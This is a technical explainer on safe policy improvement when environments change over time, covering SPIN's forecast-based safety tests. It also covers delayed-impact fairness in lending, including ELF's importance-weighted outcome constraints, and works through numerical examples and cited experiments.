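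A test of OPFV used KuaiRec, a dataset from a video-sharing app. Policies were learned from one month of data, and their value was estimated in the next. The reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by the video's length. Policies learned with OPFV had an average value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for the best method that assumed stationarity. Over 10 runs, the standard deviation was about 0.6 for both OPFV and Prognosticator, so the difference between their averages is only about one standard error if the runs were independent.

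In their simulations, OPFV did best when performance had a strong seasonal pattern. When the pattern was weak, it did about as well as the other methods. A safety test would still need a confidence interval around OPFV's estimate.

Jumps cause a different problem. Suppose a new law permanently cuts a policy's performance from 8 to 3 after episode 2. A straight line fitted to the first four episodes (8, 8, 3 and 3) predicts −1.5 for episode 6. If the law instead takes effect after episode 4, the data contain no sign of it, and the forecast remains at 8.

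Autocorrelated noise, in which one bad month tends to follow another, makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive months, and the correlation halves with each additional month between them. In a long series with a smooth trend, the forecast's variance is then about three times SPIN's estimate, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 74% of the time.

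The independent coin tosses cause this error because they break up runs of good or bad months. If the noise is correlated within each year but independent between years, the lender could toss one coin per year and calculate the standard error from yearly groups. Djogbenou and colleagues prove that this clustered version works in the limit, where the relevant sample size is the number of years. Chandak and colleagues suggest modeling the correlation directly with time-series models.

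Importance weights require the exact probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. An automated system can record these, but a lender whose staff decided case by case would have to estimate them. If the true probability of each observed action was 0.5 and the lender estimates 0.4, every ratio is 25% too large. After 10 decisions, the weight is 9.3 times its correct value, and collecting more episodes won't correct this error.

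SPIN also assumes that the lender's own past decisions don't drive the change, a restriction that *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) addresses.

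## Deciding whether to replace a safe policy

The lender already has a way of handling overdue loans, which SPIN treats as the safe policy. To decide whether to replace it, the lender needs two forecasts, because the safe policy's future performance is uncertain too. SPIN's requirement is

Pr(J(a(D), k + Δ) ≥ J(π_safe, k + Δ)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns and π_safe is the safe policy. Keeping the safe policy always satisfies the inequality, so SPIN returns it where a classifier's safety test would return NSF.

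### Comparing two forecasts

SPIN computes a lower bound on the candidate's future performance and an upper bound on the safe policy's, each with error probability δ/2. It replaces the safe policy only if the lower bound is above the upper bound. A worse candidate can replace the safe policy only if at least one bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ if the bounds are valid. SPIN's bootstrap bounds are approximate, so the actual probability can be higher than δ.

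Suppose the safe policy has a forecast of 6.5 and an upper bound of 7.4, while a candidate has a forecast of 8 and a lower bound of 7.1. The candidate's forecast is better by 1.5, but the lender keeps the safe policy because the candidate's lower bound is below the safe policy's upper bound.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be. If each forecast has a standard error of 1 and roughly normal errors, the candidate's forecast must exceed the safe policy's by 3.9 to pass at δ = 0.05. A single lower bound on the difference between the policies would require a lead of only 2.3 if the errors are independent, or 1.6 if they have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if both policies usually choose the same actions. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference directly, although for data from a fixed population. SPIN could do the same by fitting its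 trend to the difference in each past episode.

SPIN's pseudocode, as printed, is even stricter. It passes δ/2 to a function that halves it again, so each bound has an error probability of δ/4.

### Searching, testing and starting again

SPIN runs in a repeating cycle:

1. Use the current policy for a batch of Δ episodes.
2. Split the new data between a training pool and a test pool.
3. Search the training pool for a candidate.
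4. Compare the candidate with the safe policy on the test pool.
5. Adopt the candidate if it passes, and return to step 1.

The search looks for the policy with the highest lower bound rather than the highest forecast. It would prefer a policy with a forecast of 8 and a lower bound of 7 to one with a forecast of 9 and a lower bound of 5, because the first is more likely to pass the test. The search adjusts the policy's parameters by gradient ascent, using calculations of how the bootstrap bound responds to small changes in them. To save time, it uses a simpler bootstrap interval with 200 repetitions, and the more accurate interval is used only in the test. The search also favors policies that keep some randomness in their actions, because the chosen policy will generate the data for later estimates, and a nearly deterministic policy would make later importance weights very large.

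Like other Seldonian algorithms, SPIN tests its candidate on data that the search hasn't used. Ideally, each test would also use new data, but Chandak and colleagues keep the old test episodes and add to them because discarding them would make the intervals much wider.

Because of this reuse, successive tests are not fully independent. Suppose a few lucky test episodes make a poor policy look good in March. SPIN adopts the policy, which then generates the April data that shape the next candidate. That candidate's test also includes the lucky March episodes.

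Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, calculate how much reusing a test set widens the margin for language-model systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. If the search receives only whether each candidate passed the test, the margin needs to account only for the possible patterns of acceptances. With at most A acceptances in N decisions, there are at most (N + 1)^A patterns, which adds A·ln(N + 1) to the logarithmic term inside the margin's square root.

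For 12 decisions, at most three acceptances and δ = 0.05, Hamm and Zhang's formula gives a margin 1.8 times as wide as that of a single test on the same data. Dividing the data into 12 fresh test sets would make it 4.3 times as wide. In SPIN, too, old test episodes affect the search only through the decisions they led to, so a similar correction might be possible. But the formula assumes independent test items from an unchanging source, and SPIN makes no correction.

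The choice of reference policy also matters over many cycles. In SPIN's overview, an accepted candidate replaces the safe policy. Suppose the lender replaces policy A with B because B will earn 7 in spring and A only 6. In summer, B would earn 4, so a candidate C that earns 5 is an improvement. But A would have earned 8 in summer, which a comparison with B alone can't show. The lender could also forecast A in each cycle and require the candidate to beat both A and B, without dividing δ further.

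Hamm and Zhang found a related problem even when the test stays the same. Their rules allow a small loss in any category of task if the average improves. They ran simulations where gains in one category often hurt another. When each category was checked only against the latest version, some category fell more than 0.2 below its starting score in 20% to 58% of runs. Checking against the starting version reduced that share to under 1%.

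### When both policies get worse

SPIN's guarantee is relative to the safe policy, so a policy it adopts may still perform unacceptably. Suppose the lender's safe policy earns 6.5 per loan today, but a recession is coming. For next quarter, the upper bound on the safe policy's earnings per loan is 3.5, and the lower bound for a candidate is 4. SPIN correctly adopts the candidate, but the lender may earn much less than it does today. Similarly, a new insulin dose could be safer than the original prescription and still be dangerous.

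The lender can add a minimum by requiring the candidate's lower bound to exceed both the safe policy's upper bound and a fixed level, such as 5. Both comparisons use the same lower bound, so this doesn't use more of δ. But if no candidate reaches the minimum, the safe policy may be even further below it. The lender then needs another fallback, such as having experienced staff handle the loans.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes the same criticism of methods that guarantee only improvement over a baseline. It adds a shield, which removes risky actions before the algorithm chooses a policy. The user lists unsafe states and target states. The method puts a confidence interval around the probability of each possible transition and calculates the worst-case chance of reaching a target without passing through an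 unsafe state. It removes any action for which this chance is too low.

On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and usually improved both average and worst-case performance. It checks only the risk from each state onward, so the total risk over an episode can exceed the chosen limit.

An average can also improve while one group of borrowers does worse. In Hamm and Zhang's language-model experiments, one prompt had to work for six kinds of task. Without a check on each kind, 13 of 30 runs at some stage used a prompt that scored more than 0.2 below the starting prompt on one kind of task, even though the average had risen. None of these losses remained in the final prompt, so an evaluation at the end would have missed them.

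### The recommender and diabetes experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulations at a safety level of 95% (δ = 0.05). In the first, a system recommends products to a user whose interests follow a seasonal cycle. The safe policy recommends each product with a probability proportional to its initial reward.

The second uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is one day in a patient's life, with 1,440 one-minute steps. The policy sets the insulin dose before a meal using

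dose = (current glucose − target glucose)/CF + meal size/CR,

where CF and CR are numbers that a doctor would tune to the patient. The safe policy uses values that are nearly optimal at the start. The patient's body then moves back and forth between two known configurations, which change factors such as insulin sensitivity. The simulator's equations are nonlinear, so performance needn't follow any trend that SPIN can fit exactly.

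The researchers used four speeds of change, from 0 (a stationary environment) to 3. The comparison algorithm also has a safety test, but computes its confidence intervals from average past performance. For each algorithm, speed and simulation, they averaged the results over 1,000 hyperparameter settings instead of choosing the best one. The settings varied the number of episodes between updates and the search. For SPIN, they also varied the number of basis functions, so SPIN sometimes couldn't represent the true trend.

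Each cell in the recommender table gives the normalised gain over the safe policy, then how often the algorithm used a policy worse than the safe one. The percentages after SPIN are the shares of data used for searching and testing.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, 50/50 | 0.62 / 0.0% | 0.28 / 4.7% | 0.21 / 6.4% | 0.18 / 6.6% |
| SPIN, 75/25 | 0.56 / 0.0% | 0.22 / 3.6% | 0.17 / 5.1% | 0.14 / 5.4% |
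| SPIN, 25/75 | 0.48 / 0.0% | 0.29 / 4.6% | 0.21 / 6.5% | 0.19 / 7.0% |
| SPIN, 50/50, search for highest forecast | 0.70 / 0.2% | 0.28 / 4.9% | 0.24 / 6.3% | 0.19 / 7.1% |
| Stationary safety test | 0.85 / 0.0% | 0.12 / 19.8% | 0.07 / 15.3% | 0.07 / 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 0.73 / 9.4% | 0.22 / 37.6% | 0.16 / 40.2% | 0.19 / 38.6% |

When the user's interests did not change, the stationary test gained more than SPIN and was just as safe. When they did change, SPIN gained more than twice as much as the stationary test and violated the safety constraint much less often. Forecasting without a test had the most violations at every speed of change, so even a test that wrongly assumed stationarity was safer than relying on the forecast alone. Searching for the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound made little difference as long as SPIN still applied its test.

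With equal shares of data, SPIN exceeded its 5% target at speeds 2 and 3, with rates of 6.4% and 6.6%. Each setting had 10 runs, for 10,000 in total, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The likely causes are small samples, too few basis functions and reused test data. The experiments can't separate these causes, because no version of SPIN used fresh data for every test. If the experiments followed the printed pseudocode, the intended rate was 2.5%, and SPIN exceeded it by more.

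These rates are also averages over settings, so some settings may have been much less safe. As with NSF, periods in which SPIN kept the safe policy count as successes, so the failure rate among its replacements must be higher than the overall rate.

In the diabetes simulation, the two tests produced similar gains, but only SPIN kept violations near 5%. The stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but it also adopted policies worse than the original prescription, which offset that advantage.

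The diabetes violation rates are less direct because the researchers couldn't calculate each policy's true performance. Instead, for each episode, they compared the average return of all the replacement policies with that of the safe policy, so a good replacement in one run could hide a bad one in another. Both simulations also change in repeating cycles, which suits the sine and cosine waves that SPIN fits, and neither tests a sudden jump or a permanent decline.

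### Why slow drift caused the most violations

The stationary test failed most often at speed 1, the slowest change. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster change makes past performance vary more, which widens the test's confidence intervals. New policies then usually fall short of the confidence the test requires, so the safe policy stays in place.

Suppose the new policy's advantage over the safe policy follows a wave between +3 and −3, starting near its peak. The lender has 20 monthly estimates of this advantage, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The next table shows typical results from a stationary test of the average advantage, using Student's t at δ = 0.05.

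| Length of the cycle | Average past advantage | Lower bound | Decision | Average advantage over the next 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | Adopt the new policy | −1.0 |
| 10 months | 0 | −0.9 | Keep the safe policy | Not relevant |

With the slow cycle, the 20 months of data cover only the quarter of the cycle in which the new policy is ahead. The estimates all favor the new policy, so the interval is narrow, and the lender adopts the policy just as its advantage disappears. With the fast cycle, the same 20 months cover two full cycles, with both good and bad results, and the lender can see that the policy isn't reliably better.

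A lender therefore can't assume that a stationary test is safe just because conditions change slowly. Its safety depends on how much performance changes between when the data were collected and when the lender will use the policy. Sufficiently slow change would be harmless, but the experiments don't show how slow it would have to be.

### Later work assumes a fixed environment

Most later research on safe policy improvement has tried to get more from limited data, or to handle larger problems. The usual guarantee is

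Pr(J(new policy) ≥ J(old policy) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is a small loss that the user will accept. J has no episode number here because one fixed MDP generates both the data and the future.

SPIBB, a common method, counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old policy. The threshold needed for a proof can be very large. With 10 states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.9, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a standard bound puts it at about 3.5 million observations of each action in each state. Users therefore often set a much lower threshold and accept a larger possible loss.

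*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces this burden by pooling data. If a component can fail with the same unknown probability in many situations, the method counts observations from all those situations together. It also rules out some actions that no optimal policy would take. In experiments, these two steps together cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude. But the method assumes that the transition probabilities never change. In a drifting environment, an action with thousands of old observations would pass the threshold even if those observations no longer described its effects. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues has the same weakness because its intervals describe a single MDP.

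*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) works online with a learned model of the environment and limits how far each update can move the policy. For a constant C between 1 and 2, the new probability of any action must be between 2 − C and C times the old one. If C is 1.2, an action with a probability of 0.5 can move only to between 0.4 and 0.6. With finitely many states and actions, choosing the best policy within these limits at each step provably never reduces performance and eventually reaches the optimum. The practical version matched or exceeded strong standard methods on 57 Atari games. In a changing environment, though, even an unchanged policy can get worse, so small updates can't provide the same guarantee.

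Sawarni and colleagues let a treatment policy abstain, leaving the decision to the baseline policy, when several nearly optimal policies disagree about a patient. The algorithm produces k candidates by varying a bonus for abstaining, tests each at error level δ/k, and returns the first whose improvement over the baseline has a positive lower bound. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more observations, this method improved on the baseline most often, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer.

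Unlike the other methods, this one has a result for a changed population. If outcomes may shift by up to a given Wasserstein distance, choosing the policy that does best in the worst case is equivalent to learning with an abstention bonus of half that distance. But the safety test doesn't account for this shift, and still assumes that the test data represent the patients the policy will treat.

Language models now have a similar fallback rule. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) chooses N above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive, and otherwise keeps N = 1. The bounds hold for all values of N simultaneously, but only as the sample becomes large. The method of Prinster and colleagues gives a finite-sample guarantee, but it also assumes a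 stationary environment.

### Methods that allow the environment to change

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) studies an agent in a changing environment, modeled as a sequence of tasks that each have their own rewards and transition probabilities. Its safety requirement differs from SPIN's because it must hold only on average. The paper also assumes that the agent knows when the task changes, whereas a lender facing a gradual rise in unemployment would have no signal marking the change.

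*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers environments that change with a hidden factor, where violations can occur if the change is faster than the agent's adaptation. It aims to minimise violations, not to limit the probability of adopting a worse policy. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions whether the constraint itself should stay fixed, since a safety rule written for the original conditions may no longer identify dangerous actions.

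Some methods have proofs that assume a limit on the total change in rewards and constraints over time. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) explains that these methods guarantee sublinear regret, meaning that the total shortfall from a good reference policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. A total shortfall of 100 over 10,000 episodes averages only 0.01 per episode, but all of it could occur within one month. SPIN's guarantee instead applies to the next decision.

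*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives a high-confidence guarantee that each update improves performance in an environment that reacts to the policy. The error probabilities add up, so five updates, each with an error probability of 0.01, all improve performance with probability at least 0.95. The guarantee requires the estimation error at each step to be small compared with the improvement still available, which becomes harder as the policy approaches its best performance.

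## Delayed impact: testing the later effects of decisions

A lender can keep its false-positive rates within a limit and still leave borrowers worse off. A borrower who repays builds a credit history, while one who defaults may struggle to borrow again for years. To protect a group's later finances, the lender needs a constraint on that outcome.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of lending to show that fairness rules meant to help a disadvantaged group can lower its members' credit scores.

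### How equal approval rates can lower scores

In the model, a bank makes one round of decisions. Each applicant has a credit score, which determines the probability p of repaying. Repayment raises the score and default lowers it. Applicants without a loan keep the score they had. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set the changes to +75 and −150 points, so a loan changes a borrower's score on average by

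75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.8.

Suppose group A consists of five equal bands, and the bank approves the people most likely to repay first. The last column of the table shows the average score change over the whole group, including people without loans.

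| Repayment probability | Score change per loan | Bank profit per loan | Approval rate if the bank lends down to this band | Average score change in group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +52.5 | +0.50 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 0.75 | +18.8 | −0.25 | 40% | +14.3 |
| 0.60 | −15.0 | −1.00 | 60% | +11.3 |
| 0.45 | −48.8 | −1.75 | 80% | +1.5 |
| 0.30 | −82.5 | −2.50 | 100% | −15.0 |

The last two columns trace what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises while the bank adds people who will probably repay, peaks when the bank approves 40% of the group, and falls below zero at about 82%. A bank that maximises profit approves 20% and raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues call it "relative harm" when a rule does worse for the group than profit maximisation, and "active harm" when the group's average score falls. They prove that profit maximisation never causes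 active harm if the bank needs a higher repayment probability to profit than the borrower needs to benefit, as it does here.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of both groups. Suppose 90% of group B have a repayment probability of 0.92 and the rest have 0.50, so the bank would like to approve 90% of the group. The most profitable shared approval rate depends on how many applicants belong to each group.

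| Group A's share of applicants | Most profitable common approval rate | Average score change in group A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −6.8 |
| 20% | 80% | +1.5 |
| 30% | 60% | +11.3 |
| 50% | 40% | +14.3 |

When group A is small, the bank would rather make bad loans to a few people in A than turn away many good customers in B. When the groups are equal in size, the same rule gives group A its best possible outcome. A demographic shift can therefore make a helpful rule harmful even if nobody in either group changes. Equalising true-positive rates would not fix this. If group A made up 10% of applicants, the bank would approve about 89% of the group, and the group's average score would fall by 5.6 points.

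This also limits what we can conclude from guarantees about approval rates. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes a shield, a program that overrides some of a model's decisions so that the running rate of favourable decisions converges to a target with probability 1. If the model approves 30% of a group and the target is 40%, the shield eventually changes about 10% of the decisions. The proof covers only the decisions, and a group can reach its target approval rate while its scores fall.

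### The verdict depends on the assumed effects

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent less to everyone, and demographic parity did not lower that average. Equal true-positive rates and profit maximisation did not lower it in either case. The scores and repayment rates came from real data, but the researchers assumed that a score rose by 75 points after repayment and fell by 150 after default.

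Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the advice. Suppose a rejection lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, perhaps because the person turns to a more expensive lender. A loan is then better for the applicant than a rejection when 225p − 150 is above −50, or p is above 0.44, and group A's best approval rate in the example rises from 40% to 80%. A rule that increases lending is also more likely to help if the bank systematically underestimates group A's scores, because the bank is then lending the group too little.

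Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank with a reliable model of outcomes should directly maximise group A's average score change, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, raising the approval rate from 20% to 40% would add 3.8 points and halve the profit on group A, from 0.10 to 0.05 units per applicant.

A loan can also change the lender's later profit. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extended the model so that the same applicants return with their new scores. When the lender expects just to break even on an applicant, repayment gives it a better customer next time, and after a default it can reject the next application at no further cost. Lending slightly below the break-even point therefore pays off later, as long as repayment raises the score.

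The team prove that, under certain conditions, a policy with little or no weight on fairness does worse once deployed than some fairer policy that leaves neither side worse off. The result is simplest when fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group. In the tests on credit-score data, a default subtracted 150 points and a rejection subtracted 50. When repayment added 37.5, 75 and 150 points, fairness weights (on a scale from 0 to 1) below 0.09, 0.19 and 0.27 respectively were poor choices in this sense. When fairness meant equalising the groups, the policy also rejected more white applicants, and the lender's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

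Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case where the lender's accuracy improved because borrowers did worse. They assumed that scores fell by 150 after a default and could never rise. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and became less likely to repay. The lender then correctly rejected more of them, which raised its accuracy. A lender that monitored accuracy after deployment would have concluded that its decisions were working well.

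All these results require someone to know how decisions change scores. They describe whole populations and include no test that allows for sampling error.

### ELF: using outcomes that people have already had

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for a model of the effects. Its algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), is a Seldonian classifier that learns from records of what happened to people after an earlier classifier's predictions. Each record contains a person's features X, true label Y, fairness attribute S, the earlier classifier's prediction Ŷ and the later outcome I (higher is better), such as savings two years after a loan decision.

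The constraint sets a floor τ under a group's average outcome:

g(θ) = τ − E[I_π | ξ].

Here π is the new model with parameters θ, I_π is the outcome a person would have if the lender used π, and ξ is the event that the constraint covers that person, for example that the applicant is a woman.

The lender has only seen outcomes under the old model β. Both models must be stochastic: π(x, ŷ) and β(x, ŷ) are the probabilities that they give prediction ŷ to someone with features x. ELF multiplies each observed outcome by an importance weight:

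Î = [π(X, Ŷ) / β(X, Ŷ)] · I.

As in SPIN, the weight corrects for how often each model makes a given prediction, so Î has the same mean as I_π.

For example, suppose the held-out data contains 1,000 women, half with strong applications and half with weak ones. The lender approves everyone the model predicts will repay.

| Application and prediction | Probability under old model | Probability under new model | Weight | Women in the data | Average savings |
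|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, will repay | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 400 | $3,000 |
| Strong, will default | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Weak, will repay | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 200 | $500 |
| Weak, will default | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 300 | $1,000 |

The women's savings averaged $1,800 under the old model. The weighted average, $1,925, is an estimate of what their average savings would have been under the new model. This estimate does not rely on a theory of why a loan helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones.

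The safety test applies the t bound to these weighted outcomes. With m held-out people in ξ, the upper bound on g is

U = τ − (mean of Î) + t₁₋δ,m₋₁ · σ̂ / √m,

which must be at or below zero for the candidate to pass. If savings have a standard deviation of $1,000 within each row of the table, σ̂ is about $1,690 and the margin at δ = 0.05 is $88. With a floor of $1,800, U is −$37 and the candidate passes. ELF can use Hoeffding's inequality instead, but the weights stretch the range of the data. If savings lie between $0 and $10,000, a weight of 1.5 extends the range to $15,000. The margin becomes $580 and the result is NSF.

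Weber and colleagues prove that ELF is Seldonian, provided the conditions of the chosen bound hold, and that its probability of returning a fair model approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, if a model exists that satisfies the constraint by some margin. The method extends to other constraints, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' outcomes, through the same interval arithmetic as Shifty. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) studies one such gap, the difference between two groups' expected improvement in qualifications. It splits this gap into a direct effect of the policy, a delayed effect and a spurious part, which could help a lender see why a model fails a test of the gap.

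### An estimated floor

A natural choice for the floor, τ, is the group's average outcome under the old model, so that the new model must do at least as well. Weber and colleagues calculate this average from the data, but their theorem assumes τ is a fixed number. In the savings example, an average over 1,000 women has a standard error of $46. If the lender estimated the floor from a separate sample of that size, a new model no better than the old one would pass the test about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

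If the lender uses the same women for both averages, the errors largely cancel, because a sample of unusually good savers raises both. The test then becomes much stricter than δ requires. A simple change would solve both problems. The improvement over the old model is the mean of

[π(X, Ŷ) / β(X, Ŷ) − 1] · I,

so the lender can compute a lower bound on this mean and drop τ altogether. In the example, the estimated improvement is $125 and the margin falls from $88 to $35.

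### What the old records must contain

The weight is valid only if the old model had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make. Weber and colleagues point out that many classifiers, such as neural networks with a softmax output layer, give every label a positive probability. But this meets the condition only if the lender draws each decision at random from those probabilities. If a bank approves everyone above a cutoff and no one below it, β is always 0 or 1, whatever probabilities its network produces, and the bank has no data on how applicants below the cutoff would have fared with a loan.

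A drawback of deliberate randomness is that the lender must reject some applicants it expects to repay and approve some it expects to default. In other settings, randomness may be unacceptable. Valdrighi and colleagues, in their paper on delayed costs, mention the example of deciding bail by a coin flip.

The old predictions must also depend only on the recorded features. Suppose loan officers overrode the model for applicants who impressed them in person. Approved applicants would then differ from rejected ones in ways the data don't show, and the weighted estimate of the loan's effect would include savings that approved applicants would have had anyway.

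Finally, among people with the same features, label and fairness attribute, a given prediction must lead to the same distribution of outcomes whichever model made it. This is plausible for a single loan, since the borrower's bank balance doesn't depend on whether a neural network or a linear model approved the loan. It is less plausible if the new model changes how many people get loans. If it approves loans for ten times as many bakeries in one town, each bakery will probably earn less than the few in the old data.

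### The foster-care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on US records of young people in foster care. The classifier used five work and education features to predict whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving the programme. The team resampled the job labels so that they depended on both race and the features. The old model was a logistic regression.

The later outcomes were synthetic. For a prediction Ŷ of 0 or 1, the team generated

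I = αŶ + (1 − α) · noise,

where the noise had a mean of 2 for white youth and 1 for Black youth. The number α sets how much the prediction matters. The main results use α = 0.9. ELF had to keep the average outcome of each race at or above its average under the old model, with δ = 0.1 for each. A candidate must pass both tests, so the chance of returning a model that violates either constraint is also at most 0.1. A third constraint required an accuracy of at least 75%.

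In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned an unfair model. It returned no models with fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 records it returned a model in 91% of trials. The baselines were logistic regression and three methods that enforce fairness definitions such as demographic parity and equalized odds. None of their models satisfied both outcome constraints. With 1,000 records, ELF's accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the baselines, and the difference shrank as the data grew.

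At 4,096 records, ELF returned about 455 models. None violated the constraints, which puts the true violation rate below about 0.7% at 95% confidence, far under the 10% allowed. The rate is probably low partly because the candidate search doubles the margin when it predicts whether a model will pass, so it favours models that satisfy the constraints comfortably. It probably also helps that the team calculated the floors from data that include the test set, which makes the errors partly cancel.

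In the formula for I, the noise doesn't depend on the prediction, so a group's average outcome is α times its share of positive predictions, plus a constant. The constraints therefore only require the new model to give each race positive predictions at least as often as the old one did. A model that gave everyone a positive prediction would satisfy both constraints, though it might fail the accuracy requirement. A favourable decision can't hurt anyone in this simulation, whereas such harm was the central danger in Liu and colleagues' model. The baselines failed because they weren't required to keep these rates up, and the failure rates don't measure how far the baselines fell short.

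The experiment checks that the weights and bounds work together when ELF isn't given the formula. The team also varied α from 0 to 1. ELF still returned no unfair models, but it needed more data as α fell, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 84% in the hardest cases. At α = 0, predictions have no effect, so every model is exactly at the floor and no amount of data can show that one is better.

### The world must wait while outcomes mature

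ELF's guarantee holds only if conditions stay the same from when the data are collected to when the model is used. Weber and colleagues call this ELF's main limitation and note that it matters more for delayed impact than for ordinary classification. Suppose a lender measures savings two years after each decision and trains a model in January 2027. The most recent decisions it can use date from January 2025, and the loans the new model approves during 2027 will show their effects in 2029. The lender is therefore assuming that a loan will do for a borrower in 2027–2029 what it did in 2025–2027 or earlier, even if interest rates or employment change.

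A recession could cut the average savings of approved strong applicants from $3,000 to $2,000. The new model's average would then be $1,475, which is below the floor of $1,800 but above the old model's $1,400. A constraint requiring improvement over the old model would therefore still hold, but other changes could violate it. For example, if a free advice service raised the savings of approved weak applicants from $500 to $2,500, the old model, which approves more of them, would have an average $175 higher than the new model's.

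The lender could group the weighted outcomes by year of decision and extrapolate the trend, as SPIN does. But because outcomes take two years to observe, even a forecast for this year's loans must extend two years past the newest data.

### Adding a weight for group proportions

If the only change is in the mix of regions, the lender can correct for it by multiplying ELF's weight by Shifty's. The combination isn't part of either method, but it follows from the two derivations. Let φ(t) again be region t's new share of the people in ξ divided by its old share, with a prime marking quantities in deployment. Then

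E[I′_π | ξ′] = Σₜ Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) · E[I_π | ξ, T = t]

= Σₜ φ(t) · Pr(T = t | ξ) · E[(π(X, Ŷ)/β(X, Ŷ)) · I | ξ, T = t]

= E[φ(T) · (π(X, Ŷ)/β(X, Ŷ)) · I | ξ].

The first line assumes that nothing changes within a region, and the second applies ELF's result to each region separately. The lender can then run the usual safety test on the product φ(T) · (π/β) · I. If the lender knows only a range of mixes, it can require the candidate to pass at every mix in the range.

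*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (2020) uses the same kind of product for more general shifts, where the distribution of all the features may change. The user then has to estimate the first factor from samples of both populations. Most of this estimation is unnecessary when the shift is in known regional shares.

Multiplying the two weights requires stronger assumptions than using either alone. The make-up of each region's applicants and the effect of a loan within each region must both stay the same over the years that outcomes take to mature. That effect also must not depend on the region's share of applicants, an assumption that could fail if a lending boom in region 2 drives up local rents. ELF's conditions must also hold within every region. If the old model was random in region 1 but used a fixed cutoff in region 2, the combined estimate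 fails even though the pooled data look random enough.

The increase in variance comes from the squared weights. If the policy ratio π/β has the same distribution in every region, the average square of the combined weight is the product of the average squares of its two factors, so the effective sample sizes multiply as well.

| New model compared with old | No shift | 70/30 to 40/60 | One group from 0.6% to 30% |
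|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities | 100% | 70% | 6% |
| Savings example | 82% | 57% | 5% |
| Approves 90% where the old model approved 10% | 12% | 9% | 0.8% |

The figure depends on where the two models disagree. In the savings example with the 40/60 shift, it is 57% if they disagree equally in both regions and 67% if they disagree only in region 1. If they disagree only in region 2, the growing region, it falls to 43%, because the same people get both large weights. A lender that expects region 2 to grow should therefore randomise more of its decisions there, well before it needs the data.

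### When only borrowers have outcomes

ELF needs a later outcome for everyone, including people the lender rejected. A bank can follow its own borrowers, but it may never learn what happened to the applicants it rejected. It also observes repayment only for people who got a loan.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this second gap when decisions also change the applicants over time. It shows that measuring fairness among accepted people alone can be useless. For example, the true-positive rate is the lender's acceptance rate among people who would repay. If it is measured only among accepted applicants, it is 100% in both groups, so the difference between groups is always zero.

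They predict the missing labels and limit the error that wrong predictions can cause. Suppose the lender compares the shares of women and men who would repay. It rejects 60% of women and 40% of men, and its predictor overstates repayment by 5 percentage points among rejected women but is right on average for rejected men. The estimated share for women is then 0.6 × 5 = 3 points too high, enough to hide a real gap of that size. They prove that the true gap is at most ω if the estimated gap and the error from the predictions are each at most ω/2.

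Nobody can observe the predictor's errors on rejected people, so the method estimates them by reweighting accepted people who resemble them. The uncertainty grows with the square root of the average squared weight, the same quantity that causes the increases in the table above. To keep the weights small, the method counts everyone whom any earlier policy might have accepted. If three policies each independently had a 10% chance of accepting a person, the chance that at least one would accept them is 27%.

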